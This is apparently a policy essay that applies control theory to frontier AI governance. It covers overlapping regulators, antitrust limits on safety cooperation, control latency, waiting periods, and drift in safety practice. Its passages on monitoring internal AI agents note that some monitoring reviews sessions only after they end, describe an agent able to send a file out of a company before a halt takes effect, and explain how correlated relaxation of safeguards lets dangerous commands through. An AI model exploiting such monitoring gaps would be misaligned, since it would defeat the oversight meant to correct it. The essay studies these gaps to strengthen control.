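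The GPT-5.6 process worked better as a control loop than the Fable process. Officials saw the model before the public did, the testing centre examined it, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported its clearance after further tests and meetings. OpenAI also made changes during the talks, as Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports. But officials had no published standard for clearance, so neither OpenAI nor its competitors could learn from the decision what to do next time.

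Meanwhile, nobody in the US government was responsible for some comparable models. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, was among those that reproduced the attack demonstration in Anthropic's tests. Anyone can download the weights of models like it, so no agency can withdraw them. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) notes that the federal framework leaves out open models and depends on voluntary cooperation, which laboratories in rival countries have little reason to offer. Similarly, California's law did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face.

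By October the administration was trying to bring these controllers together. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported a new coordinating group under the Director of National Intelligence that included the vice president and Bessent. The Commerce Secretary had earlier invited two White House officials to help manage the testing centre. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the White House then planned to move three of the centre's officials under those two, citing coordination problems with Commerce. The move would shorten the path between the people who test models and the people who decide, but it would also give the testers a political superior with an interest in the results.

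### State laws and federal pre-emption

The president has also tried to reduce the overlap with the states. In December 2025 he signed an order against state AI laws that he considered obstructive, and under it the Justice Department set out to challenge such laws in court. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* links this order to the June one. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. *Pre-emption*, by which federal law overrides state law, normally requires an act of Congress or a regulation based on one. Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on them.

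Supporters of pre-emption reasonably complain that fifty legislatures could each define an incident differently, even though a developer offers the same model in every state. California and New York already set different reporting deadlines. State officials also lack the classified information that the NSA uses to judge a model's hacking ability.

At present, however, federal and state rules overlap little. The federal framework covers access to models before release, while SB 53 covers disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers. If Congress cancelled the state laws without replacing their duties, it would remove a small overlap but leave a large gap. Some federal bills would fill part of that gap. Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes one bill that would add transparency duties, independent audits and security tests, and another that would require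 the Commerce Department to notify Congress of serious incidents.

California's SB 53 offers a less drastic way to remove duplication. It lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's, provided the federal rule is at least about as strict. SB 53 also uses pre-emption, barring Californian cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

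### Antitrust law and cooperation on safety

Antitrust law may prohibit companies from doing what safety officials ask of them. In September 2026, President Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That same month, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported.

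US law punishes competitors for agreeing to restrain trade, but not for reaching the same decision separately. The plaintiffs must therefore show that the leaders' statements reflected an agreement. But even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. Before the suit, Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the mere possibility of antitrust action might deter companies from working together on safety.

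The legal risk depends on the form of cooperation. Companies that test each other's models or exchange incident reports can still compete on products and prices, although they must be careful with commercial secrets. A joint pause is harder to defend, because the companies would be agreeing to limit what they produce, which can let competitors raise prices. But if several companies are approaching the same dangerous capability, a joint pause may also be the measure a safety regulator most wants, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers to the others.

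Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work does not have to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, since companies could use an exemption to delay a smaller rival and call the delay a safety measure. But guidance would protect companies only from the agencies that issued it. Protection from private plaintiffs such as the subscribers would require a statute, like the one Congress passed in 2015 to let companies share information about cyber threats.

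### One controller or several

Several controllers can catch one another's mistakes. Suppose three authorities examine a dangerous model, any of them can stop its release, and each has a 20 percent chance of missing the danger. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent

Now suppose that each would wrongly block a safe model 5 percent of the time. The chance that at least one does so is:

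1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14, or 14 percent

Three vetoes therefore prevent most of the missed dangers but nearly triple the mistaken refusals. The benefit depends on the authorities making mistakes independently. If all three rely on the same test report from the developer, an error in that report misleads them all, and the chance of missing the danger stays near 20 percent.

Separate controllers are also harder to capture. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that secretly gives one political party early access to a powerful model and denies it to the other. Under the current framework, no authority outside the executive branch approves such choices. The testing centre is also vulnerable. By November it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its reports and, as ABC News reported, was informally answering to a White House office.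 Some hope the move will bring more money to the centre, whose yearly budget of $10 million is an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics fear that officials could soften its findings, but the White House cannot tell California or the AI Office what to conclude.

Legislators can also learn from differences among jurisdictions. If New York's three-day deadline produces hasty reports that officials later have to correct, other states can choose a longer one. But someone has to compare the results, and running 50 state experiments would be wasteful if three or four could show the same thing.

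The arguments for a single controller are speed and accountability. A company facing an emergency has one office to contact, and the public knows who was responsible if the response fails. Frazier suggests a compromise based on US trade policy, where Congress gave one office "primary responsibility" without abolishing the others. The National Cyber Director could have a similar role for cyber risks. The office now has many duties but little power over other agencies, so its influence depends on how close the director is to the president. A lead office would not settle conflicts with California or the EU.

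Aviation regulators responded to the conflict at Überlingen by requiring pilots to follow the collision-avoidance device even if a controller contradicts it. An equivalent rule for AI might let any authorised regulator restrict a model for a short period, even if another has permitted its use, while a named body reviews the evidence. The time limit matters because every additional authority with this power increases the number of mistaken restrictions. Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe deployments if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

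Overlap is also safer when one authority must perform each task and the others check its work than when they all share a general duty. The checkers need some information of their own, and a report that reaches one authority should reach any other that has the power to respond. A shared measure of danger would also help. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale for rating techniques that get around a model's safeguards. It would score how much ability a technique adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily someone can find it. If Commerce and Anthropic had had such a scale in June, they might still have disagreed about Fable, but they could have identified which score they disagreed about.

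Developers also need to know who is responsible for each decision. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration declined in November to produce key documents about its testing framework, despite an earlier agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Officials have good reason to keep the hacking tests classified, but they could publish which office makes each decision, how long it has and where a company can appeal.

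## Delay: regulation that acts more slowly than AI changes

A controller with clear authority can still act too late. *Control latency* is the time between a change in the controlled process and a corrective action taking effect. It has five parts: detecting the change, reporting it to the controller, deciding what to do, having others carry out the decision, and waiting for the process to respond.

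Carlucci and colleagues give an example of a correct order that comes too late. The safety team at a generic AI developer orders the shutdown of an agent after it has already produced harmful output. The warning may have been stuck in a queue or lost on its way to the team, or the team may have seen the danger at once but the company's procedure for approving a shutdown took too long. A faster off switch would not help much in either case, because the delay occurs before the team gives the order.

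OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. But the generic developer's monitoring takes about 30 minutes to raise an alert. If a company had both systems and gave the order as soon as the alert arrived, stopping the output would account for only about 2 percent of the delay.

The delay before the alert may also be much longer than 30 minutes. According to Carlucci and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that their agent monitoring reviews sessions after they end. A harmful command in the first minute of a ten-hour session could go unnoticed for about ten hours. A warning about a piece of code may also arrive after a reviewer has accepted the code, and removing code is usually harder than rejecting it.

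### Latency from the off switch to the statute

The ranges below are rough estimates drawn from the cases in earlier sections and the timetables in this one.

| Part of the delay | Automated halt | Company decision on a model | Agency order | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Seconds if monitoring is live; otherwise minutes to hours | Days to weeks of testing or use | Days to months | Months to a year |
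| Reporting | Seconds | Hours to days | Hours to weeks | Months |
| Decision | Seconds if automatic; minutes to hours if a person decides | Days to weeks | Hours to months | Nine months to three years |
| Implementation | Under a minute | Hours to days | Hours to days | Three months to more than four years |
| Effect | Immediate | Immediate on the company's own servers | Same day, if the company complies | Months, as companies change their practices |
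| Total | Seconds to a day | One week to two months | Days to most of a year | 18 months to nine years |

Detection is slow for outsiders partly because measuring a model takes work. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements may come some time after a model's release, and that it may skip some models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the capabilities of public models were becoming harder to measure.

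Periodic reporting also adds delay. A quarterly summary covers events up to three months old, even if the company sends it the day the quarter ends.

An agency can act quickly if it decides on little evidence. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to the model. It lifted the order 18 days later. A measure of a controller's speed should include both periods, because correcting a mistaken order also takes time.

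Legislatures also vary in speed. California's SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and took effect about a year later, on 1 January 2026. But the governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, so the state had been working on the problem for longer.

### How quickly information goes out of date

Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every D months. Information that is τ months old then understates the current level by a factor of

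2^(τ/D)

If capability doubles every four months, current AI systems are 2^(12/4) = 8 times as capable as year-old information indicates. Each further delay multiplies this factor, so if an official then takes another four months to decide, it rises to 16.

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's *time horizon*, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put its doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR revised its estimates in January 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* summarised the result as growth of ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a year-old figure would be too low by a factor of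 ten instead of eight.

The doubling time may have shortened since. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is based on measures other than time horizons, but if time horizons sped up as much, they would now double every 1.8 months. At that rate, the year-old figure would be too low by a factor of about 100.

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. If the 3.6-month doubling time were off by 10 percent, time horizons would grow by a factor of between about 8 and 13 in a year. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

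Equal tenfold increases in task length can reflect different gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to regular, so the problem mainly affects comparisons with older models. A model also does not become ten times as dangerous when it can handle tasks ten times as long, because the danger depends on the task and the safeguards.

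### How much delay a controller can tolerate

Old information is a worse problem for a controller that acts on it repeatedly. A simple equation from control theory illustrates this. Let x be the gap between what AI models can do and what their safeguards can handle. Left alone, the gap grows at a rate a. A controller reduces it in proportion to its size, but sees the gap only as it was τ months ago:

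x′(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t−τ)

Here x′(t) is the rate at which the gap changes, and k, the *gain*, is how strongly the controller reacts. To find out whether the gap can shrink, try a solution of the form x(t) = e^(λt), which grows if λ is positive and shrinks if λ is negative. Substituting this and rearranging gives

k = (a − λ)·e^(λτ)

With no control, k is zero and λ equals a. As k increases, λ falls until the right-hand side reaches its maximum, at λ = a − 1/τ. If k increases further, the controller overshoots because it keeps correcting a gap that has already closed, and the gap starts to oscillate. These oscillations either die out more slowly than the gap did at the best value of k, or they grow.

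The lowest growth rate that any constant gain can achieve is therefore a − 1/τ. This is below zero only if aτ is less than 1. Since a quantity that doubles every D months grows at a rate of ln 2/D, or about 0.69/D, the condition becomes

τ < D/0.69 ≈ 1.44 D

If the gap doubles every four months, the limit on delay is 5.8 months. A controller with a three-month delay could halve the gap about every 4.3 months. A controller with a twelve-month delay could at best slow the gap's growth to a doubling every 7.7 months.

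| Doubling time | Year-old information is too low by a factor of | Longest delay at which control can work |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's original estimate) | 3.3 | 10.1 months |
| 4 months (the example above) | 8 | 5.8 months |
| 3.6 months (January 2026) | 10 | 5.2 months |
| 1.8 months (if growth has since doubled in speed) | 100 | 2.6 months |

This is an illustration, and the last column is not a deadline for regulators. The equation assumes that the gap is a single number, that it grows at a constant rate and that the delay never changes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a similar gap between capability and control, but notes that neither has an agreed measure and that safeguards may still have an adequate margin while the gap widens. The equation also assumes that the controller responds in fixed proportion to its last observation, whereas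 a legislature may do nothing for years and then pass a law.

The doubling times also apply to AI progress in general. For a system that halts a single agent, the delay has to be compared with that agent's speed. An agent that runs one command a second can run 35 before OpenAI's halt takes effect, and one may be enough to send a file out of the company.

The most important assumption is that the controller knows nothing about the growth rate or the effects of its own recent actions. A controller that knows both can calculate the present gap from the old one and act on that. If the calculation were perfect, any gain above *a* would work however long the delay. Anthropic did something similar in November when it declared, based on what it expected from future models, that it had met its threshold for accelerated research.

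Errors in a forecast grow with the delay it has to cover. Someone who thinks capability doubles every 4 months, when it doubles every 3.6, will underestimate the level a year ahead by about 20 percent and the level five years ahead by a factor of three. Specialists make larger errors than this. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five hours. By early March, METR had measured about 12 hours for a new model, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Forecasts can therefore make up for a delay of some months, but a law that relies on a five-year forecast needs a mechanism for revision.

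### Waiting periods and a delayed training run

A controller that can't act faster may be able to slow the process instead. In the equation, halving the growth rate helps as much as halving the delay. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation with a waiting period. A company that trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. Although delay weakens a controller, it slows growth when it occurs inside a reinforcing loop, and the proposal aims to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. Anthropic is adopting a 14-day version as an experiment.

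*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models how AI might speed up its own development. Gould and Bostock ran the project's model separately, with superintelligence as the milestone, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026).

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to later milestones |
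|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months until AI can do nearly all white-collar work; 126 days until superintelligence (60-day wait) |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks until AI can do nearly all white-collar work; 37 days until superintelligence |

Gould and Bostock explain that the gain is modest because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the proposed wait would yield about four months. The two sets of results agree well, but they come from the same model, so they do not confirm each other. In the estimates for the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The ranges around these medians are wide.

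In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. Häggström compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop rather than slow down a little. Häggström optimistically supposes that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability, but even then the waits would add up to only twelve weeks.

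A waiting period also gives controllers time to act, which may matter more than delaying a milestone. How much time they need depends on the task. METR's tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal monitoring each took three weeks, so a similar exercise would not fit into 14 days. Its study of research acceleration at Anthropic took more than eleven weeks, which would fit into 90 days but not 60. Anthropic hasn't said that anyone outside the company must finish an assessment before the 14 days end. The wait works as a control only if someone can extend it when the tests find a problem.

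Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to alignment work. Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues, though he suspects this estimate is slightly low. Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve its security and alignment, and six weeks of extra work by a larger team could help with that much more than the two-to-three-day estimate suggests.

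### The EU AI Act from proposal to application

The EU AI Act is a clear example of a slow control loop. The EU amended it in 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives the new dates.

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| March 2024 | The European Parliament approves it | 35 |
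| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act applies | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring apply (originally August 2026) | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules apply (originally August 2027) | 87 |

Even at METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, time horizons would double nine times in 63 months, growing about 500-fold.

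*Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) describes how the Commission's draft sorted AI systems into tiers by the risk of their use. General-purpose models did not fit these tiers because they have no single use. They became popular before the legislators had finished, so the negotiators had to add a separate set of rules for them.

The postponements have less to do with the speed of AI. The Commission proposed them in November 2025, largely because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready, so a delay in one controller caused a delay in another. There is a reasonable argument for postponing a rule that companies don't yet know how to follow, but people who apply for jobs through high-risk systems will wait another 16 months for its protection. The duties on developers of general-purpose models kept their original dates.

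### The pacing problem and the defence of slow law

Legal scholars call the growing gap between technological change and the law's adaptation the *pacing problem*. Liu connects it with the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its consequences, but is too deeply embedded to change easily by the time those consequences are visible. Liu writes about robots and other AI systems with bodies, but his way of measuring delay applies more widely. He counts a government as having responded only when it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review or delivers funded help, not when it gives a speech or holds a preliminary consultation. He also warns that a quick response means little if officials see only a small share of what companies are doing.

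Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* for acting early on limited information. They compare AI to a pandemic, in which closing a border works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it, and may achieve little by the time they know more. The comparison is strongest for irreversible harms, such as the theft of a dangerous model, and weaker for harms that build up slowly and that a later law could still correct.

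Some people also defend slow lawmaking. Reuel and Undheim favour faster, more adaptive rules, but they acknowledge that political thinkers have long treated stable law as a condition of due process and legal certainty. People need to know what the law requires before they can obey it. Hearings and votes take time, but they give those affected a chance to object. Commerce's hasty order on Fable shows how poorly a measure can fit the danger without hearings and votes.

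A quick law may also regulate the wrong thing. If the EU had passed the 2021 draft within a year, its risk tiers would have been in force when ChatGPT appeared. Reuel and Undheim think the Act might then have been largely ineffective for general-purpose models. The long negotiation let legislators correct the mistake before it became law, so some of the delay was useful.

Companies can act faster than any legislature, but they are not elected. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's admission that commercial incentives make AI's risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A company can also end a voluntary waiting period as quickly as it began one. Governments' faster instruments can be reversed quickly too. President Biden's October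 2023 executive order on AI lasted 15 months before President Trump revoked it.

The case for slow law is convincing for who has power over developers, what rights people have and how large the penalties are, because these should not change with each new model. It is much less convincing for a compute threshold or a list of dangerous capabilities, which can be out of date within a year. A statute can leave such details to a faster controller. Kolt and colleagues point out that the AI Act would be hard to amend but lets the Commission change certain provisions, and relies on standards and a code of practice for others. The Commission can change the compute threshold, for example.

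Changing rules faster can lead to shallow rules, weak oversight, uncertainty for companies and capture by the industry, according to Reuel and Undheim. Each revision gives developers another chance to influence the result, and they can usually send more experts than anyone else. The AI Act addresses part of this by letting elected politicians stop a revision. After the Commission adopts a new threshold, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Including drafting time, even this quicker route could exceed the limit of about five months that the equation gives at the January 2026 rate of growth.

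## Drift toward unsafe practice under competitive pressure

A safeguard that worked when a company adopted it can weaken without anyone deciding to abandon it. *Drift* is an organisation's gradual movement toward unsafe practice through decisions that each seem reasonable. The best-known model of drift comes from Jens Rasmussen, a safety researcher at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, and Leveson built on it when she developed STAMP.

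### Rasmussen's model

Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) divides the control of a hazardous process into levels, from government down to the work itself, much like Leveson's later hierarchy. Each level faces its own disturbances, such as political change at the top, financial pressure in the middle and new technology at the bottom.

Rasmussen pictures everyday practice as a point that moves within three boundaries. Beyond the first, the company fails financially; beyond the second, staff have more work than they will accept; and beyond the third, work is unsafe. Managers cut costs to avoid financial failure, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both habits push practice toward the safety boundary.

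People usually notice when money or time runs short, but they may get no sign that they are close to an accident, especially when several safeguards protect against the same danger. If someone skips one check, the others still hold and nothing happens. That person's risk then depends on which checks other people have skipped.

Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Truck companies had overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry carried too many passengers. Operations managers had moved the ship to a port that required a different docking procedure, and they put the crew under time pressure. Each decision saved somebody money or effort, but none of the people making these decisions could see all the others. Rasmussen concludes that without the particular mistake that sank the ship, another would probably have caused an accident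 later.

Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins help for long, because people adapt and use them up. Safety campaigns push practice back from the boundary of safe operation, but only while they continue. He prefers to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it.

Leveson adopted Rasmussen's hierarchy of controllers and his idea that drift has a direction. People look for cheaper and easier ways to work, so an analyst can predict roughly where practice will go and try to prevent the drift. She applied this to Bhopal, where the plant had put off maintenance, cut its workforce and switched off the refrigeration. A similar leak the year before had done far less harm.

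Rasmussen and his colleague Inge Svedung later developed a version of the model that treated the upper levels as a control system but described what happened at each level as a chain of events, and they concentrated on operations. In STAMP, Leveson extended the control model down to the machinery, added the design process, and gave analysts a list of ways that control can fail. Rasmussen's account better explains why people drift toward unsafe practice, but STAMP is better for identifying which controller should have stopped them.

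### The same boundaries in AI development

| In Rasmussen's model | In AI development | Likely effect on safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Financial failure | Revenue and investment must cover the cost of computing | Each week of delay postpones income while the computing bills continue |
| Pressure from the market | Customers can switch when a rival releases a stronger model | The company has less time to wait for test results |
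| Unacceptable workload | Staff can read only so many alerts and code changes | They take samples, rely on summaries or hand the work to software |
| Unsafe work | A model's abilities exceed its safeguards | The company may learn this only after the fact |

Testing time is vulnerable to cuts because shortening it relieves both the financial pressure and the workload. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy required evaluations every three months. The company finished one round three days late in 2024 and then extended the interval to six months, according to its public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It reasoned that rushing makes tests worse. That is sensible, but the change also meant that a model could improve for twice as long between tests.

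Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that competition for market share also distorts companies' research spending, and that they invest too little in safety research because they pay for it up front while others share the benefits. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument about shared benefits is standard economics.

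The safety boundary is unusually hard to see in AI. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds for biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

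### Normalisation of deviance

After studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of drift *normalisation of deviance*. People come to regard a breach of a safety norm as normal because they have repeatedly got away with it. This can happen without anyone knowingly trading safety for profit. The managers who approved Challenger's launch believed it was safe.

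*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, September 2026) applies this idea to AI companies using three historical cases.

Before Challenger's last flight in January 1986, engineers had repeatedly found erosion in the rubber seals of its booster rockets. Each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. On the night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued that cold weather could make the seals fail. By then the burden of proof had reversed, and they had to show that the launch was unsafe. NASA went ahead, and all seven astronauts died.

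Operators at Three Mile Island had for years handled small faults with informal workarounds that they did not systematically report. When an unfamiliar combination of faults occurred in 1979, neither their training nor their procedures matched what was happening in the reactor.

Boeing updated its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, mainly to compete with Airbus quickly and cheaply. It added software that could push the nose down, then gradually gave the software more authority while letting it rely on a single sensor. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

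From these cases and earlier research, Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms, and they argue that all four are present in AI development.

| Mechanism | Evidence offered for AI | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Competition among a few companies and between the United States and China | Much of the cited support is theory about races, not records of particular decisions |
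| False assurance from past success | Companies treat good test scores and uneventful releases as signs of safety | The attack on Hugging Face shows that containment failed, but not that earlier successes had made staff complacent |
| Structural secrecy, in which the division of work keeps warnings from decision-makers | Safety researchers have resigned, citing the priority given to products | People who resign may differ from those who stay |
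| Erosion of independent oversight | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies | Outside oversight of AI began weak, and legislators have since added to it |

The last mechanism, the erosion of oversight, fits AI least well. The FAA had regulated Boeing for decades before its oversight eroded, whereas the first state and European duties on frontier developers date from 2025 and 2026. AI companies do evaluate their own work, but that reflects a shortage of oversight rather than its erosion.

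The historical cases also can't show how often drift ends in disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and investigators did so because the cases ended badly. An organisation that relaxed its rules and had no accident would have left no comparable record. A review of 33 studies found the same dynamics in industries from oil to health care, so the dynamics are probably common, but the review doesn't show that they usually kill people.

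Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", and that the same resignations and policy changes could come from organisations that are learning. To distinguish learning from drift, they propose checking whether a company's revisions follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or competitive events, which would suggest drift.

### An experiment with an AI race

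In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (July 2026) tested whether competition affects how individuals behave. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more in each round, whatever the other player did.

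The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

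The researchers preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90 percent did not play more safely than those facing 60 percent, and a separate test of people's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The more interesting results come from analyses the researchers decided on afterwards.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Maximum risk of 10 percent against 60 percent | 64 percent of choices unsafe against 56 percent, a small to moderate difference (0.34 standard deviations) |
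| Maximum risk of 60 percent against 90 percent | 56 percent of choices unsafe in both groups |
| Rival chose unsafe development in the previous round | Odds of an unsafe choice about 2.4 times as high |
| Each step further behind, if both had just played safe | Odds about 1.3 times as high; statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113) |

The study's title is therefore stronger than its evidence. The effect of falling behind is borderline even in the situation where it is clearest. When the researchers estimated a single effect of position across all situations, players who were ahead chose unsafe development slightly more often, though this result was not significant either. One possible reason is that unsafe choices put players ahead. The response to the rival's last move is much better supported, since it held in every version of the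 main analysis that included it.

A laboratory game like this can show that people take more risks after a rival does, even when their general appetite for risk explains little. But because every participant had a rival, it can't show that competition itself caused the risk-taking. The danger also fell only on the winner, whereas an unsafe AI model can harm people who never entered the race. A company has a board, lawyers and staff who may object, and it has far more than £2 at stake. The experiment makes it more plausible that the pressure Rasmussen described affects individual choices, but it gives little evidence of how strong that pressure is inside a company.

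### Several safeguards weakening together

Carlucci and colleagues describe how drift could affect a company's internal AI agents even if nobody breaks a rule. In their model, the safety team and company leaders set the policies for giving agents tasks, limiting what agents may do, reviewing their code, and monitoring them. Each policy changes a little over the months for good reasons.

- Staff need agents to finish a job, so they grant exceptions to the agents' permissions, and the exceptions accumulate.
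- Analysts are tired of false alarms, so they remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything.
- The number of code changes grows, but the review requirements stay the same, so each change gets less attention.
- A new model arrives, and nobody updates the standing instructions written for the old one.

Carlucci and colleagues call this *correlated control drift*, because all the changes respond to the same pressures and move in the same direction. If four safeguards each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions, and their mistakes are independent, all four will miss 1 dangerous action in 10,000. If each safeguard is then relaxed and misses 20 percent, all four will miss 16 in 10,000. Each change only doubles one safeguard's misses, but together the changes multiply the combined system's misses by 16.

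The real result could be worse, because the mistakes would probably stop being independent. If staff trust agents to run a certain kind of command, they may grant a permission for it, remove the alert for it and skim the code that contains it. A dangerous command of that kind could then pass through all four safeguards while the company's documents still listed them.

Such changes are hard to judge one at a time, as when a company removes a monitoring rule that has never caught anything. The rule is probably useless if it was meant to catch a common mistake. But a rule against a rare catastrophe should almost never trigger, so the fact that it hasn't is weak evidence that the company can do without it.

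Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that this drift happens at a real company. A developer could check for it by tracking how many exceptions it has and how old they are, and by comparing how much code its agents write with how much time reviewers have to review it. If exceptions expire and review capacity grows with the workload, the pattern probably doesn't apply there.

### The revisions of Anthropic's scaling policy

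Outsiders can't see most changes in a company's daily practice, but they can compare versions of its safety framework. By July 2026, Anthropic had published nine versions, from the first in September 2023 to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The table covers the first eight.

| Version | Main changes | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Ties stronger safeguards to higher capabilities, with a pause if the safeguards aren't ready | New risks could emerge rapidly |
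| 2.0, October 2024 | Doubles the interval between evaluations; widens an exception for competitors' behaviour | Rushed tests are of lower quality |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; splits the threshold for AI research in two | Clarifies which capabilities need stronger safeguards |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats its current security standard must stop | A minor revision |
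| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment; adds risk reports and public safety goals | Competitors, slow government action and ambiguous thresholds |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies the research threshold; states that the company remains free to pause | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers | None in the log |
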